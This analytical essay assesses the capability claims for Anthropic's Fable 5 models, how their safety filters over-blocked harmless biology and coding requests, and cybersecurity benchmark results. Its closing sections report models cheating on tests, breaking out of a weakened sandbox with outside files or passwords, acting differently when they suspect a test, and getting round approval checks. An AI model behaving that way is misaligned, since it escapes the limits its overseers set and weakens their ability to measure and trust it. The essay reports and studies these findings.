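Osmani discusses the filters in detail but gives no example of someone who overlooked the model's skills because they were thinking about AGI. Ethan Mollick, by contrast, tested Fable 5.2's skills in November to decide whether it was AGI. He gave it hard tasks in several fields and described in One Useful Thing where it fell short. Osmani's worry applies better to people who treat one record score as a sign of AGI. Osmani himself ends his post by calling Fable 5 a glimpse of where AI is going.

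### Two bugs and a larger test

Osmani supports the claim of a step change with two coding examples. Fable 5 found a bug in video-call software that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had both missed. It also worked out, without being told, which unusual cases a linear-algebra routine had to handle.

Cases like the first can easily arise by chance. Suppose three equally good models each have a one-in-three chance of finding a hard bug. The chance that Fable 5 finds it and the other two miss it is:

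1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 ≈ 15%

Even if the three models were equally good, someone who tried seven such bugs on all three would expect about one story like Osmani's. Osmani doesn't say how many bugs he tried.

Better evidence comes from Every, a company with early access to the model. On its test of senior engineering work, Fable 5 scored 91 out of 100, compared with 63 for Opus 4.8 and 62 for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder. The code-review company CodeRabbit also found Fable 5 strong on loosely specified coding tasks, though less precise than Opus 4.8 at reviewing code. These results support Osmani's claim as it applies to programming. But by the time he wrote, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol, which he thought had benchmark scores similar to Fable 5's but felt very different to use.

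### Why the filters flagged harmless questions

Osmani listed harmless requests that the filters had sent to an Opus model, including "What is a cell?", a plea for help with nicotine withdrawal, a statistics calculator for clinical trials, and code with a variable named DNA. His favourite was a question about which lobe-finned fish the model liked best. These examples show that the filters flagged harmless requests, but not how often.

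He also wrote that any text containing the letters "bio" could trigger the filters, but his example, "dependency", doesn't contain them. Neither do "robust control theory" and "dynamical systems", which are also on his list. Bai (2026) reports in *I guardrails di Claude Fable 5 fanno scattare falsi positivi* that the security specialist Matt Suiche had a similar theory that the filters reacted to keywords.

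The filters are trained AI systems, so a list of forbidden words won't reliably predict what they flag. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the filters also check everything the model reads, including stored memories, files and search results. Text the user never typed can therefore trigger a fallback, which may be what happened with "dependency".

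Osmani thought a US export-control review had probably caused the strictness by pushing Anthropic to make the filters more sensitive. That doesn't fit the biology filter, because Anthropic had chosen to block almost all biology from the day the model launched. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a fallback the day after the launch, two days before the government forced the model's withdrawal.

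His explanation fits the coding problems better. According to *Fable's return and fallout*, the government lifted the export controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards against a cybersecurity risk that Amazon researchers found. Anthropic acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

### Whether the false alarms fell

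Osmani expected many of the unnecessary fallbacks to disappear quickly. Anthropic's own figures mostly bear him out, although the filters first became stricter.

| Date (2026) | Change | Effect reported by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Launch of Fable 5 | Filters act in less than 5% of sessions |
| 1 July | Return with a new cybersecurity classifier | More harmless coding requests flagged |
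| 7 August | Narrower biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 |

The November figure combines a fall of about 60% in cybersecurity blocks with one of about 40% in biology blocks, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If these two subjects account for nearly all blocks, about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were for cybersecurity:

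0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%

Biologists complained loudly, but by the autumn most blocks probably affected people working with software.

Multiplying the successive reductions gives a rough total. Biology blocks would be at 9% (0.15 × 0.6) of their level at launch, and cybersecurity blocks at 16% (0.4 × 0.4) of their level just before Fable 5.1, when the stricter July classifier was in force. The true totals could be quite different because Anthropic measured different things each time. In August it said that all biology-related fallbacks had fallen by 85%, but in September its *Made with Fable 5.1* gave that figure only for harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine.

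A drop in blocks also doesn't necessarily mean that a filter has become more accurate. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic began letting the public model look for software vulnerabilities, though not build attacks that use them. Because the rule changed, the drop included blocks that had been correct under the old rule as well as false alarms.

All these figures come from Anthropic. Le Goff, in *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %*, points out that users can't tell from the 55% figure how likely their own requests are to be blocked. One independent tester asked Fable 5.2 for a plan to defend an app against attacks but still got an answer from Opus 4.8.

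### The users who were still blocked

Better tuning helps people whom the filters block by mistake, but it does much less for people whose work Anthropic means to block. In November, Fable 5.2 still blocked most biology research, as well as penetration testing, in which security specialists attack a client's systems to find weaknesses. These users mostly could not use the capability that Osmani called "the story".

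Fable 5.2 passes flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May. A security researcher who paid for the company's best model in November could therefore get answers from one more than five months old, and so lose more than the newest model's lead over the previous one. Bai reports that when Fable 5 launched, Valentina Palmiotti of IBM complained that it refused anything even loosely connected with cybersecurity, including reading a blog post.

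The immunologist Derya Unutmaz found that standard cancer terms triggered the filters, according to Il Software's *Claude Fable 5: Anthropic cambia le regole e scatena polemiche*. The narrower August classifier may have reduced this problem, but Anthropic still advised against using Fable 5 or Fable 5.1 for professional biology and drug development. It also charged for biology requests that the filters refused before the model wrote anything, to discourage organised attempts to get round the filters.

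Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, objected to the whole approach, arguing that concentrating these abilities in a few hands slows science and does more harm than good, according to Goldman. Anthropic replies that the same help could let someone make a biological weapon. It reported that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and give a malicious user abilities they could not find elsewhere.

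Anthropic lets vetted biologists and security specialists apply for Mythos, the version of the model with fewer restrictions. In September, access to Mythos 5.1 was limited to a group of US organisations, but by November Anthropic had expanded both its verification programmes. Verification can help a drug company more than a better classifier can, because the drug company and a weapon-maker may ask the same question.

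Anthropic can also look for misuse after the model has answered. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation after every response. On Fable 5, the system flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Checks like this could let Anthropic use narrower filters in some subjects, but they can't replace filters where a single answer could do serious harm, because they run after the user has the answer.

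### Limits that users cannot see

Osmani agreed with the critics about transparency, which he called his "one firm ask". He accepted that Anthropic might have to keep some details of its filters secret, since people could use those details to attack the model. But he wanted users to know when the system had handled their request differently.

Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, agreed with Osmani about the model's ability and called it a "remarkable leap", but the hidden limits on AI-development requests made him unwilling to trust it in his own field. When Anthropic made the limits visible, he praised the quick change but said that it did not fully repair the trust, according to Interconnects. Tuning a hidden limit so that it affects almost nobody can't solve this problem, because a researcher who gets a poor answer still can't tell whether they are one of the few affected.

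Anthropic came to accept much of this argument. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), it called its choice to hide the limits "the wrong tradeoff". The company had already made the limits visible by the time Osmani wrote, which was most of what he was asking for.

Anthropic limited Fable 5.2 in a different way, by holding back gains during training in some research skills that could speed up AI development, such as improving the design of language models. Help Net Security reports that the model performs about as well as Claude Opus 5.5 in these areas. Anthropic disclosed the limit, but it can't notify users each time the limit applies, because the model never learned to do better.

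If a company deliberately limits a model's skill at AI research, that also affects forecasts, because tests of that skill show only the minimum the company could have achieved. The public may then see slow progress in the skill that would let AI speed up the arrival of AGI.

### Strict filters as a sign of ability

People who dismiss complaints about filters can also miss that strict filters can be a sign of a capable model. Understanding AI explains that Fable 5's filters were so strict because, without them, the model had the same hacking skills as Mythos. A company with a weak model would have little reason to annoy its customers with such strict filters.

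The strictness of a model's filters is a poor measure of its ability. In July the filters on Fable 5 became stricter while the model stayed the same. Between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, blocks fell by more than half while the underlying model got better at finding flaws. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled the discovery measures of Mythos 5.1. Filters also reflect a company's caution, its skill at building them and pressure from governments, so direct tests of the model are much better evidence of its ability.

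### Why hacking skill matters without AGI

A model that can break into computers could do great damage, such as stealing a hospital's records, even if it did other tasks poorly and met none of the definitions of AGI. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview and the government's action against Fable 5 were both about cybersecurity, and neither depended on predicting when AGI will arrive.

Estimates of Mythos Preview's lead in cybersecurity differ. Epoch AI combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into an index and put the model about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?*, written a month earlier, found the two models essentially tied and put Mythos Preview less than a month ahead.

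Epoch AI gives two reasons for the difference. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5, not the stronger version Anthropic gave its partners in April. Several of the first benchmarks were also too easy to separate the best models. Point Estimate relied most on CyberGym, where Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%, but Epoch AI considers that test essentially saturated. Newer, harder tests showed a large gap. The later estimate is therefore better, although its interval is still wide.

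The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a more realistic trial. It built a simulated company network on which a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert more than ten hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 later succeeded in 2 of 10, but the difference is too small to rank the two models.

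Claude Opus 4.6 had already completed 28 of the 32 steps in its best attempt, so finishing the attack may have needed only a modest gain in skill. A small improvement can have a large effect on a long task. If a model had a 90% chance of success at each step, independently of the others, it would complete all 32 about 3% of the time. At 96% per step, it would do so about 27% of the time.

The network was easier to attack than many real ones because it had no human defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The April version later completed, in 3 of 10 attempts, a harder network that no other model had completed.

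### Finding flaws and fixing them

Epoch AI's index mostly measures skill at building attacks, which is different from skill at finding flaws. To gauge flaw-finding, Epoch AI counted the serious flaws disclosed by 21 organisations whose software Anthropic's partners had been checking. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May.

Some of that rise may have come from spending. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was much better than earlier tools. Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantages were fewer false reports and better judgement about which flaws were serious. Both are useful because people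 have to check the reports.

Epoch AI expected the counts for those months to rise further, because public records of flaws lag behind their discovery. It also concluded that if everyone had access to models like Mythos Preview, organisations would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks. Defenders can benefit from the same skill. According to Help Net Security, Mozilla says that each round of work on Firefox with Claude models during the year left fewer and subtler bugs to find.

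If one model can find a flaw, another probably can too, so each month the flaw stays open gives attackers more time to find it with a model of their own. Zhang and colleagues cite an Anthropic report from September which found that AI-assisted attacks had spread from state-backed groups to criminals and political hackers. Defenders need to repair flaws faster regardless of when AGI arrives.

### Cheating on tasks

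Osmani's comparison with a colleague leaves out trustworthiness, which people care about in colleagues. A model can be very capable and still cheat, as Mythos Preview did on some of Anthropic's tests.

More capable models don't necessarily behave worse. Reviewing Mythos 5.1's training data, Anthropic found that the model tried to cheat less often than Mythos 5 and succeeded less often. The company also tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what a model can reach. The models could solve most of the tasks only by breaking out. Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security.

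The latest result may mean that Mythos 5.2 is better at staying within limits, or that it recognised the test. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 both voiced suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Such suspicion can also distort measurements of ability. Mowshowitz reports results from Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated business. Fable 5.2 suspected that failing suppliers and customer complaints were traps. It placed small orders, missed bulk discounts and paid 40% more for its goods. Its disappointing result may therefore reflect its reaction to being tested more than its business skill.

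### Work that is hard to oversee

The more a model does on its own, the harder it is for people to notice when something goes wrong. According to The Decoder, Mollick could follow few of the hundreds of small decisions Fable 5 made on large projects. He compared himself to a client who describes the job, pays for it and judges the result.

Anthropic's automated tests of Mythos 5.1's behaviour similarly gave it less visibility into very long tasks and work shared by several agents. At the launch, the company also acknowledged that the model could sometimes get round the approval steps and automatic checks meant to control its actions.

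This hardly matters for Osmani's video-call bug, because an engineer can run the repaired software and see whether it works. It matters much more when a model spends days on a research project and the user can judge the result only by knowing how the model reached it.
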